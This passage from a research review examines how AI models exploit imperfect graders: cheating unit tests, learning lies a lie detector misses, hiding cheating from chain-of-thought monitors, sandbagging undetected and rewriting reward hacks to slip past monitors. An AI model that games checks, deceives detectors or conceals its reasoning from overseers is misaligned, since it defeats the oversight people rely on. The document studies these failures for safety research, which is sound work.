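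Zhang's result is reassuring about average accuracy, but much less so about a safety property that allows only rare failures. Throughout training, about 7% of the rewarded programs were actually wrong. The theory predicts that this share would fall towards zero if the grader missed errors at random. If the safety property allowed one failure in a million, a 7% share would violate it even without growing.

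The study also tested only models with at most 1.5 billion parameters on short tasks, and its comparison could not reliably detect gaps between 0.2 and 1.5 points. On held-out tasks with incomplete tests, training on the original tests left the model 1.6 points behind in the main experiment but put a second model 1.4 points ahead. The study has a single author, who discloses that language models wrote and ran the training and analysis code.

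### How general the contrast is

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey of 58 studies that whether a model can find and repeat an error matters more than how often the error occurs. Several studies of real graders support this conclusion. Li and colleagues trained a model with a language model judging its mathematics answers, and 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. The danger also extends to graders that are not language models. Helff and colleagues used a fixed program to check logic problems, and its rewards diverged from the true scores from about step 250.

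A better grader can keep misses from becoming more common during training without eliminating them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two language models as graders that checked answers against lists of criteria. A panel of stronger models provided the reference verdicts. The weaker grader agreed with the panel 76% to 82% of the time, and the stronger grader agreed 92% of the time. Gupta and Joshi report that with the weaker grader, the share of newly credited medical criteria that the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

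Whether a model discovers an exploit also depends on the model. In experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, eight models could overwrite the tests that scored them, and two learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers also trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained this kind of cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true scores collapsed. A few disguised failures in the training data can therefore make a model cheat often enough at the start for reinforcement learning to strengthen the behavior.

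There is less evidence that errors are harmless when a model can't exploit them. Besides Zhang's study, the survey cites an experiment in which Zhu and Kang replaced correct answer keys with a model's own wrong answers. The model did not collapse, but its average accuracy across five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

Attempts to repair graders have had mixed results. Li and colleagues retrained their judge to reject the empty answers and other tricks that it had wrongly accepted. The average number of misses in a training run fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judge prevented all eight of the collapses seen with the original judge across two sets of questions. A new search then found other tricks that got past the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. Only seven of the surveyed studies tested a defence against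 exploitable misses during reinforcement learning, and each covered a single task or a few models.

The evidence comes from a narrow range of systems. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Most tasks were mathematical, few models had more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results come from a single run. Gupta and Joshi also found no theory of exploitable errors comparable to the one for random errors, although *Verifier Errors in RLVR* has since begun to develop one. They found audits of the graders used for AI agents on long tasks, but no study that trained agents against such graders and measured the effects of the graders' errors.

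## Lie detectors in preference training

A language model trained on a lie detector's verdicts may stop lying or learn to tell lies that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, produced both outcomes with the same model and data. With high coverage, the model became mostly honest. When coverage fell below roughly 70%, the model lied in more than 85% of its answers, and the detector missed nearly all of those lies. Unlike the errors in the arithmetic experiments, the detector's errors were not planted. An evasive way of writing could also work on many questions, unlike a gap in one programming task's tests.

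### The data, the detector and the labellers

In *preference training*, people compare two answers to the same question, and the developer trains the model to write the kind they prefer. This can reward lying, because people may prefer a pleasant answer that they do not realise is false.

Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 simulated conversations. In each one, a user asks an AI assistant about one of its background facts, which the assistant has a motive to hide, and the dataset includes both a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one conversation, a log shows that new irrigation units have raised a farm's efficiency by 10%, although the manufacturer had promised 40%. When a financial officer asks about the units, the truthful answer is that efficiency rose by 10%, and the deceptive answer is that it rose by almost 50%.

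The researchers used 5% of the conversations to build the detector, a simple statistical classifier. It uses a model's *activations*, the internal values the model computes as it processes a text, to estimate the probability that an answer is a lie. A developer can choose the probability above which the detector flags an answer. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in the study, the detector caught about 68% of lies at a threshold that falsely flagged 0.1% of truthful answers, and about 91% at a lower threshold that falsely flagged 1%. When the threshold was low enough to catch more than 99% of lies, the detector falsely flagged over 10% of truthful answers.

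A formula stood in for the human labellers. Cheap labellers saw the answers that the detector passed, and they preferred lies. Costly labellers saw the flagged answers and recognised any lie. Each answer received a reward, and the chance that a lie won against the truthful answer was

e^(reward of lie) ÷ (e^(reward of lie) + e^(reward of truth))

| Answer | Labeller | Reward | Chance of winning against the truth |
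|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected lie | Cheap | 2 | 73% |
| Truthful answer | Either | 1 | – |
| Detected lie | Costly | −1 | 12% |

The 2025 paper gives the last figure as 5%, which does not follow from its rewards. A detected lie scores two points below the truth, but the formula gives 5% for a gap of three points, which is the gap between a detected and an undetected lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same team with the same rewards, gives 12%.

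Cundy and Gleave then trained models on these choices in two ways. In the first, they trained a reward model to predict which answer the labellers would choose. The language model then wrote eight answers to each question, and GRPO reinforced those that the reward model scored highest. The second method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), makes the chosen answer in each stored pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. It uses no separate reward model and no new answers from the language model.

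### Break-even coverage

If the detector catches a share c of lies and its misses are random, the average reward for lying is

−1 × c + 2 × (1 − c) = 2 − 3c

A truthful answer always gets a reward of 1, because a costly labeller who receives one by mistake still recognises it as truthful. Lying therefore gets less reward than telling the truth if 2 − 3c is below 1, which requires coverage (c) above one third.

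The models learned from choices rather than directly from these rewards, which moves the break-even point slightly. A lie wins 12% of comparisons if detected and 73% if undetected, so it wins fewer than half overall once the detector catches more than about 38% of lies. If detected lies won 5% of comparisons, as in the 2025 paper, the threshold would be 34%. Training could therefore still make the model honest even if the detector missed more than half of all lies, provided the misses were random.

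In general, the break-even coverage is

(reward of undetected lie − reward of truth) ÷ (reward of undetected lie − reward of detected lie)

A developer could lower the required coverage by punishing detected lies more. If the reward for a detected lie were −9 instead of −1, coverage of about 9% would be enough. This works only if the detector's misses are random, because a lie that it never catches gets a reward of 2 however severe the punishment is.

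Random reviews avoid this problem, because a model cannot learn which answers the costly labellers will check. With these rewards, they would have to check just over a third of all answers to make lying earn less than the truth. Cundy and Gleave calculate that a detector can be much cheaper if lies are rare. In one of their examples, 10% of 120,000 answers are lies, and building and using a detector with 80% coverage would take 18,000 costly labels, equal to 15% of the answers. If the labellers checked a random 15% instead, lying would earn an average reward of about 1.5, more than the truth. With the detector, lying would earn −0.4 on average, as long as the model did not learn to evade it.

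### What the models learned

Cundy and Gleave examined three trained models closely, on 100 test questions each. The untrained model lied in about 22% of its answers.

| Training method | Coverage in training | Average reward for lying if misses were random | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |

The truth earns 1, so it would have earned more than lying in all three cases if the detector's misses were random. But the second model lied almost every time. A lie earns more than the truth only if the detector misses it more than two thirds of the time, so the model must have found lies that the detector caught much less often than those in the dataset. Its answers confirm this, since almost all of them scored below the threshold used in training.

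These lies were often evasive. In one test conversation, an assistant has invented a museum exhibit about a company's environmental achievements, and a visitor asks whether anyone has verified them independently. The detector gave a plain "yes" a lie probability above 99.99%. A model trained at about 68% coverage answered that the exhibit was based on public reports and needed no independent verification, and the detector gave this answer 0.06%. A hand-written false answer using words common in the truthful answers, such as "unfortunately", received 7%.

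The comparison with DPO supports the same explanation. Both methods used the same pairs and choices, but DPO models lied in fewer than 25% of their answers at realistic levels of coverage. If the choices had only taught the models that people prefer lies, DPO should have led to a similar amount of lying. Cundy and Gleave suggest that GRPO leads to more lying because the model tries several answers to each question and learns which ones score well. A DPO model sees only one lie per question, which makes it hard to learn what made that lie successful.

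According to the paper's hypothesis, DPO models lie about as often as lies win comparisons in the training data. At 82% coverage, if a detected lie has a 5% chance of winning, lies win 17% of comparisons, close to the observed lying rate of 15%. But the correct chance is 12%, which means lies win 23% of comparisons, so the match is weaker than it appears in the paper.

Models needed higher coverage to become honest when Cundy and Gleave made the reward model more accurate by training it on the exact rewards instead of the labellers' choices. The threshold was about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model, although the paper is inconsistent about the 60% figure and its main text gives 70% or 75%. The direction of the effect still fits the explanation, because a reward model that better distinguishes detected from undetected lies gives the language model a clearer target.

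One measurement does not fit so easily. Between 88% and 70% coverage, the share of undetected lies that this reward model recognised rose only from about 35% to 55%, while the language model's lie rate jumped from about 25% to 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the first change can fully explain the second. But optimisation can turn a small change in reward into a large change in behaviour. For a model trained under a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal result is

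odds of lying = reference model's odds × e^(d ÷ β)

where d is the reward for the best available kind of lie minus the reward for the truth. Suppose the reference model lies 22% of the time and β is 0.1, the study's default. If d is −0.3, the trained model lies 1.4% of the time, and if d is +0.3, it lies 85% of the time. GRPO rescales rewards, so these figures do not predict the experiment's results, but they show why the lie rate can change abruptly when d changes sign.

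### How much the KL penalty helps

At about 70% coverage, a stronger KL penalty (a higher β) reduced lying, as the formula implies, and the lie rate fell towards zero. When Cundy and Gleave set β below 0.05, about 90% of the answers were undetected lies. At 0.001, every answer followed a template that began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest" and filled in a few words from the conversation.

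At about 90% coverage, β mattered much less. Cundy and Gleave think the data then contained too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn what those lies had in common. DPO models lied in fewer than 10% of their answers at this coverage, even with a very weak penalty.

A KL penalty protects honesty only if the reference model is honest. Cundy and Gleave also note that developers of reasoning models use increasingly weak KL penalties. They are unsure whether a penalty as strong as theirs would be practical for the most capable models.

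### Catching disguised lies with a stricter threshold

The model that lied 93% of the time had learned to score below the detection threshold used in its training, but many of its lies still scored well above typical truthful answers. A developer could catch many of them by lowering the threshold, but this would also cause more false alarms.

How many false alarms a stricter threshold causes depends on how often the model lies. Suppose the threshold wrongly flags 10% of truthful answers. In 1,000 answers, the model that lies 93% of the time gives only 70 truthful ones, so there are about 7 false alarms. The model that lies 8% of the time gives 920 truthful answers, so there are about 92 false alarms and at most 80 detected lies. A stricter threshold can therefore reveal that a model has started lying habitually, but it is much less useful for finding the occasional lies of a mostly honest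 model. The 8% model's scores were also very similar to those of truthful answers in the dataset, so there may be no threshold that separates its lies well.

### Which safety properties allow an 8% lie rate

The model trained at 95% coverage lies less than it did before training, when it lied 22% of the time. This meets the requirement that training reduce lying, but not the requirement that the model never lie to users, or lie only once in a million answers.

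Even a limit of 10% is hard to confirm from this run, because eight lies in 100 answers are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%. The count itself is also imprecise. Another language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, identified the lies, and it disagreed with human labels 9% of the time, which is more than the 8% lie rate it was used to measure.

This judge also missed some lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave GPT-4o new instructions to count misleading omissions as deception. It then found lies in 74.0% of 200 answers from a model trained at 70% coverage, compared with 57.5% under the old instructions. A person who did not know either verdict reviewed the 33 answers on which the verdicts differed and judged 28 deceptive. The old instructions were least reliable for the trained model, which often played down a problem or changed the subject. The lie rates in the 2025 paper may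 therefore be too low.

The average rate understates the risk to a user. If each answer has an independent 8% chance of being a lie, someone who asks twenty questions has an 81% chance of receiving at least one. Ordinary conversations should be safer, because every DolusChat question gives the assistant a reason to hide something. But users most need an honest answer when they ask about an embarrassing fault or a failed project.

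### Recommendations, and a test on larger models

Cundy and Gleave recommend that developers who train with a lie detector use one with coverage above 90% on the relevant kind of data. They also recommend methods that do not explore, such as DPO, a strong KL penalty towards an honest reference model, and a held-out monitor to check the result. However, DPO usually produces less capable models than GRPO.

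The researchers were unsure whether detecting 90% of lies would be enough for larger models. Detectors improve with model size, but larger models learn from fewer examples. Of the roughly 58,500 lies in the training data, a detector that catches 90% misses about 5,850, and one that catches 99% misses about 585. A larger reward model might learn to recognise undetected lies even from the 585. The researchers' tests on models with one to eight billion parameters were too noisy to show a trend.

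Hollinsworth and colleagues extended the experiment to Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. They adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every model moved about equally far from its reference model. At 99% coverage in training, the residual failure rate (undetected lies as a share of all answers) fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest, although they trained the largest only once.

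The results partly confirm the earlier worry. Larger reward models favoured undetected lies more strongly when coverage was 80% or less, but there was no clear trend at higher coverage. The larger language models still ended up lying less, which Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute to their greater honesty at the start. Before any training, the smallest models lied in about 80% of their answers and the largest in fewer than 20%. The reference model's lie rate and the reward model's preference for undetected lies predicted the final lie rate about equally well. The tendency of larger models to end up lying less may therefore not hold for a large model that starts out dishonest.

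A residual rate of 14% is also far higher than 99% coverage would suggest. Part of the reason is that the researchers measured all the trained models at one fixed threshold, at which the detector caught about 80% of the lies in the dataset in the 2025 study. If it had also caught 80% of the largest model's lies, detected lies would have made up another 56% of the answers. But there were few detected lies, so the detector must have caught a much smaller share of the lies that remained.

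The follow-up did not reproduce the sudden jump in lying. Its lie rate rose more gradually as coverage fell, reaching 57.5% at 70% coverage under the old judging instructions. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect the difference came mainly from their control of the KL penalty and from training the reward model for less time. Cundy and Gleave also co-wrote the follow-up, so it is not an independent replication.

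The team also tested a cheaper scheme that rejects every flagged answer without asking a costly labeller. A truthful answer that the detector flags then earns −1 too. If a is the false-alarm rate, the truth earns 1 − 2a on average, and the break-even coverage for random misses becomes

1/3 + 2a/3

With 50% false alarms, it rises from 33% to 67%. In the 2025 study, one model trained this way at 95% coverage lied much more often than expected, perhaps because the false alarms helped the reward model learn what the detector reacts to. The follow-up found no such increase, even with a detector that flagged about half of truthful answers at 99% coverage.

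Both studies simplify preference training. Every comparison is between a truthful answer and a lie, whereas real labellers also choose between better and worse honest answers. The simulated labellers have fixed preferences, and neither study measures how training affects the model's other abilities.

### Lies that nobody asked for

The recommendation of 90% coverage depends on which lies the developer uses to measure coverage. In one part of the follow-up, Hollinsworth and colleagues had the models write their own truthful and deceptive answers. Most of the lies followed an instruction such as "Please be deceptive in your response," but some came without one, including 271 of the 2,979 lies in the 8-billion-parameter model's test data and 122 of the 2,928 in the 70-billion-parameter model's.

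The detector separated the instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but it flagged only 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's. Both figures are far below the break-even coverage of one third. With the rewards in these experiments, the average reward for a spontaneous lie would be 1.73 at 9% coverage and 1.94 at 2%, so such lies would be rewarded more than truthful answers even before the model learned anything about the detector.

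An overall detection rate can hide this weakness. If a detector caught 99% of instructed lies and 9% of spontaneous ones, it could still catch 91% of all the smaller model's lies, enough to satisfy the recommendation. A deployed model is not instructed to deceive, so the 9% rate would be more relevant.

Hollinsworth and colleagues do not take the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the spontaneous lies it missed were subtle. Several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. In one, an assistant told a religious leader, in nearly the same words as the truthful answer, that shipments of explosives had passed through its checks unnoticed. A language model had labelled these answers as lies, and some of the labels may be wrong. Other answers were clearly misleading. One described the suppression of news from certain outlets as "a more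 curated experience".

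## Chain-of-thought monitors in the training of reasoning models

If an assistant describes suppressed news as "a more curated experience", nobody can tell from the answer alone whether it is misleading users deliberately or choosing its words badly. With a reasoning model, a monitor can also read the *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps the model writes in ordinary language before it answers or acts. These steps sometimes reveal the motive. But training also shapes the chain of thought and can make it less revealing. This happened in a 2025 experiment at OpenAI, where researchers included a monitor's verdict in the reward. In 2026, OpenAI's flagship model also became harder to monitor, although the company had tried to keep such verdicts out of the reward.

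### What a monitor gains from the reasoning

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that a monitor can usually recognise a highly destructive action without reading the reasoning behind it. Sandbagging, or failing a test on purpose, is much harder to recognise without that reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than those given only actions and outputs.

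A model writes down its reasoning partly because hard problems require it. Each pass through the network can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence, but a model that writes down an intermediate result can build on it in later passes. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, relies on this limit. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of its reasons. It claims only that if a topic is missing from the reasoning text, the model has probably not done sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about it.

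A chain-of-thought monitor may catch most failures that need long planning but far fewer of those that need none. A model can issue a single destructive command, or suspect that its current task is a test, with little thought. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that tools for examining the model's internal activity found such a suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, although the model had written nothing about it.

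OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines *monitorability* as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving someone. The company summarises it with a score called g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates, which is the same as their product:

score = coverage × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A monitor with 90% coverage and 10% false alarms scores 0.81. A monitor with 81% coverage and no false alarms gets the same score, although it misses almost twice as many failures. The score can show a model has become harder to monitor, but we can't calculate a residual failure rate from it without also knowing the coverage.

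### The OpenAI coding experiment

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published an early experiment on training against a chain-of-thought monitor in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a language model on coding tasks, where it could earn a reward by making the unit tests pass without writing the requested program. A second model read the chain of thought for signs of this cheating, and its verdict became part of the reward. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay on alignment training, the model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its chain of thought.

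The safety property was that the model should not cheat, but the trained model still cheated. The training reduced the share of cheating that the monitor caught, so a developer who watched only the number of flags would have seen an apparent improvement.

A calculation shows why the reward favoured this outcome. Suppose passing the tests earns a reward of 1 and being flagged by the monitor subtracts 1. Suppose also that cheating always passes, that honest attempts at a hard task pass 30% of the time, and that the monitor always catches cheating the model plans openly. The table gives the average reward for each approach under each of three monitors.

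| Approach | Monitor reads only the reasoning | Also reads actions, catches 50% of unannounced cheating | Also reads actions, catches 80% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheating planned openly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheating not mentioned in the reasoning | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A heavier penalty would not help in the first column. The monitor misses cheating that doesn't appear in the chain of thought, so the penalty never applies to it. The same was true of lies that the lie detector missed.

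#### Levy's objection

The other two columns represent an objection by Josh Levy, who commented on the experiment online. The monitor could read the model's reasoning but not its tool calls or its edits to the code. Levy argued that this made concealment the easiest option, because the model had to hide its intent only in its reasoning. If the monitor had also seen the actions, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than disguising the cheating in both the reasoning and the actions. Baker and colleagues deliberately withheld the actions to study the pressure on the chain of thought in isolation, and acknowledged that a monitor would more naturally see the full record.

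The table supports Levy up to a point. Access to the actions gives the monitor a chance to catch unannounced cheating, but honest work earns more only if

coverage of unannounced cheating × penalty > 1 − success rate of honest attempts

With a penalty of 1, coverage must exceed 70% if the model succeeds 30% of the time, but only 10% if it succeeds 90% of the time. Levy's remedy should therefore work best on tasks the model can already do and worst on hard tasks, where the model has the most to gain from cheating. The condition also assumes that the monitor misses cheating at random. If it always misses one kind of cheating, that kind still earns a reward of 1.

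The essay also describes an Anthropic experiment, *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models*, which rewarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 for inserting backdoors (hidden vulnerabilities) into code without being caught. One monitor read the finished code, and another read both the code and the model's reasoning. The model learned to get past either monitor when trained against that one alone. When trained against both, it could not use its reasoning to insert backdoors more successfully without alerting the second monitor.

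This supports Levy less than it may seem to. The second monitor read the reasoning and the output, which is roughly what he proposed, and it still failed when used alone. The improvement came from adding another monitor. On the other hand, the experiment rewarded backdoors, so the model could not earn a high reward without them, whereas the model in OpenAI's experiment could have earned one by solving the problems. A direct test would repeat the coding experiment with a monitor that also reads the actions.

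### Predicting which rewards do damage

Training on the chain of thought does not always make it less revealing. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) propose a way to predict when it will. Their post, *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, appeared on the blog of Google DeepMind's safety researchers and summarises their paper, *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*. They divide the reward into an *output reward*, which depends only on the final result, and a *chain-of-thought reward*, which depends only on the reasoning text. The output reward acts on the computation that the model needs to reach its answer, while the chain-of-thought reward acts on the words. The prediction depends on whether the same text can earn the chain-of-thought reward and still describe the computation that earns the output reward.

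| Class | Relation between the two rewards | Example of a chain-of-thought reward | Predicted effect on monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| In conflict | Text that scores well cannot describe the computation that the output reward requires | A penalty for mentioning cheating, when cheating passes the tests | Falls |
| Orthogonal | Some text scores well and also describes the computation | A reward for writing in capital letters | No change |
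| Aligned | Text that scores well makes the model compute in a way that improves the output | A reward for sound steps in an argument | Rises |

A model required to write in capitals can still write that it is about to cheat without losing reward, but a model penalized for mentioning cheating can't.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the classification in two environments. In the first, a coding task with backdoors, the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the second, a model had to track a series of coin flips and report the final state, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. They trained models on different pairs of rewards, using reinforcement learning in some cases and a prompt-based version of it in others. Monitorability collapsed under the rewards they had classed as in conflict and stayed high under the rest. They had also predicted that aligned rewards would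 raise monitorability, but mainly found only that it did not drop.

In the coin task, the damaging reward was a penalty for length. The model began to abbreviate, and a reader could no longer be sure what it was reasoning about. A developer who only wants shorter, cheaper reasoning can therefore create the same conflict as one who penalises confessions.

Rewards in conflict were also much harder for models to optimise than the others. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to a strong initial tendency to reason openly, which takes a lot of training to overcome. This tendency may explain why some earlier experiments found no loss of monitorability, even with rewards that seemed to encourage it. It is less reassuring for the largest models, because their developers use far more reinforcement learning than most experiments do.

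#### Does the classification predict OpenAI's result?

Kaufmann and colleagues use this type of experiment as their main example and classify it as "in conflict", which matches what Baker and colleagues found. But Kaufmann's group already knew that outcome, so the match is weaker evidence than the results from their own two environments.

The class also depends on how well the model can do the task. The model needs to cheat to get a high output reward only if its honest attempts usually fail. If it can solve the problem, it can describe its honest solution and earn both rewards, so the two don't conflict. The same penalty could therefore be harmless on easy problems and damaging on hard ones within a single training run.

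Levy's proposal also fits this scheme, because penalizing cheating that the monitor finds in the actions lowers the output reward for cheating. If the monitor catches enough, honest work gets the highest reward and the conflict disappears. Otherwise, cheating still gets more reward, and training favors leaving it out of the reasoning, as before.

The classification assumes that the chain of thought is transparent at the start of training, and it deals mainly with tasks that require the model to reason in text. It makes no prediction about failures the model can commit without writing out any reasoning.

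### Accidental training on chains of thought

Researchers disagree about whether developers should ever train against monitors. Anthropic and OpenAI aim to keep chains of thought away from their graders, and both have failed at times.

Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. The error was confined to computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and mathematics environments. In some cases the reasoning reached preference models, which score how good a response looks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

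Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it may plausibly have affected the model's ability to keep secrets. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task while being monitored, the rate of undetected success on transcripts with long chains of thought rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview is also more capable than those models, so the rise can't be attributed to the error alone.

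The safety organisation Redwood Research lists two further incidents in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. A separate error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this.

Redwood Research estimates that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to build a check that caught such errors fairly reliably. Someone who knew what to look for and inspected 100 random samples of what the reward code received would almost certainly have found an error that affected 8% of samples, since the chance of missing it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have only a 1% chance of finding an error that affects 0.01% of samples. By the 3/n rule, it would take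 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance. Redwood Research also suggests an automated test that changes only the reasoning in a stored record and checks whether the reward changes.

Anthropic otherwise keeps its monitors out of training. When it tested a key component of its reinforcement learning monitor on a set of realistic reward hacks, the component detected about 90% of them often enough to raise a severe alert. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite hacks that the monitor had reliably detected, giving it repeated attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning. About 40% of these hacks no longer triggered a severe alert. Anthropic calls this test unrealistically adversarial because the model does not train against the monitor. That reasoning depends on keeping the monitor out of the reward, which makes errors like the one in April more serious.

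#### What OpenAI could rule out

OpenAI found its own errors after it built a system that scans training runs for graders with access to the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the company's account of them. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories. OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably small because access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and the monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, the company also repeated the training and found no effect on the monitorability score.

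Redwood Research mostly agrees, and says the evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the news would otherwise have caused. To explain the remainder, its reviewer describes a hypothetical model that mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories. The grader lowers the reward in those cases and no others, and the model learns to stop mentioning it. The share of all trajectories involved would be

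1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, which is a slip in the multiplication.) OpenAI's comparison of graders would not detect so small an effect, because two graders without access to the reasoning might disagree more often than that if their instructions differed slightly. The monitorability score would not detect it either, since the rest of the model's reasoning would be as open as before.

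Even such a small share may be a lot of training. The review put the share at 150 in a million, and the reviewer finds it plausible that this much of OpenAI's reinforcement learning would exceed the total in almost all the research on how quickly such training damages monitorability. The corrected share is a tenth of that, which makes the comparison less certain. OpenAI ran several experiments with more affected samples than its released models had, and the properties it measured did not change. But a rare admission might respond to training differently from those properties.

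The reviewer thinks there is perhaps a 3% chance that the error suppressed such admissions. If it did, a monitor would probably still catch the model planning a harmful action, because the plan would appear in the model's reasoning. A safety property that limits harmful actions could therefore tolerate the error. But the developer would lose evidence about the model's aims, which is one of the few sources of evidence that could refute a claim that the model does not scheme.

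### A less monitorable model without a monitor in the reward

Until recently, OpenAI had reason for optimism about monitorability. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to degrade it meaningfully. A later article was titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. OpenAI has also published its tests so that other developers can report the same measurements.

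On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra listed a decrease in monitorability among the most important facts about the new model. The decrease is relative to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and depends on what the monitor reads.

| What the monitor reads | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Less monitorable at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap at longer lengths |
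| Actions and outputs only | More monitorable |
| Everything | Less monitorable at most lengths of output |

Most of the loss comes from shorter chains of thought. Astra leaves out or weakens the evidence that the monitor needs, and more often writes almost nothing. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of the same length, the gap between Astra and Sol mostly closed for longer ones, although it remained in two of the test environments. But this comparison removes the difference in length, which is the main thing that changed. Users choose a level of reasoning effort rather than a length, and at medium effort Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower in almost every environment.

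The better result for actions is also partly misleading. In one environment, Astra scored higher because it was worse at hiding a violation, and OpenAI found no sign that it had tried any less. In two other environments, the difference came mainly from the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

Astra also has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI tests this by telling the model, for example, to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words there. Because shorter texts are easier to control, the company compared chains of thought of similar length, from 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of them, Sol in 16.1% and the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. A model that can follow such harmless instructions may also be able to keep incriminating content out of its chain of thought.

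OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant grading of chains of thought caused this, and has largely ruled out changes to the model's architecture. Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models. Its ability to complete tasks without any written reasoning grew alongside that control. The UK's AI Security Institute suggested that the length of task Astra can manage this way may have grown about tenfold.

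If OpenAI is right about the cause, Astra resembles the simulated car more than the model in the coding experiment. Nobody rewarded the car for getting past its monitor, but the monitor's coverage still fell as its driving improved. A model that needs less written reasoning leaves less for a monitor to read. In that case, keeping the monitor's verdict out of the reward is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee that coverage will hold from one model to the next.

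#### Fewer flags from a model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI nevertheless considers Astra better aligned than Sol. Part of its evidence is a simulation in which both models continued 54,218 tasks from the company's coding work. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

Lower coverage could explain some of that difference. Suppose every flag was correct and the monitor caught 90% of Sol's failures. The table shows how many failures Astra would have committed at different levels of coverage.

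| Model | Coverage | Flags | Failures | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 90% | 73 | 81 | 8 |
| Astra | 90% | 34 | 38 | 4 |
| Astra | 81% | 34 | 42 | 8 |
| Astra | 60% | 34 | 57 | 23 |
| Astra | 42% | 34 | 81 | 47 |

Coverage would have to fall by more than half before Astra failed as often as Sol. The claim that Astra misbehaves less is therefore fairly robust, and OpenAI has other alignment evaluations to support it. But a fall in coverage from 90% to below 81% would be enough for Astra to have more *missed* failures than Sol. The residual failure rate that a safety property limits could therefore rise even though the model had improved. OpenAI's reported monitorability scores come from other tasks, so they don't show which row of the table is closest to the truth.

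OpenAI also tested Astra after instructing it to avoid detection. Astra could sandbag without alerting sandbagging monitors, and in some sabotage tasks it avoided triggering the highest alert level in OpenAI's production system. A more sensitive monitor with access to the full record caught almost all of the sabotage. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, so it expects undetected failures to come mainly from tasks that require little reasoning.

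OpenAI writes that further losses of this size would soon make it much less confident that its current monitors can detect many forms of misbehaviour. It says it will not accept a decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment, and promises more details in the coming months.

### Training the reasoning to be informative

One possible response is to train for monitorability directly. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) add a stage after ordinary training that increases the *mutual information* between the chain of thought and the output, which measures how much a reader can learn about one from the other. The method needs neither labelled failures nor a monitor's verdict, so it does not penalise the model for admitting anything.

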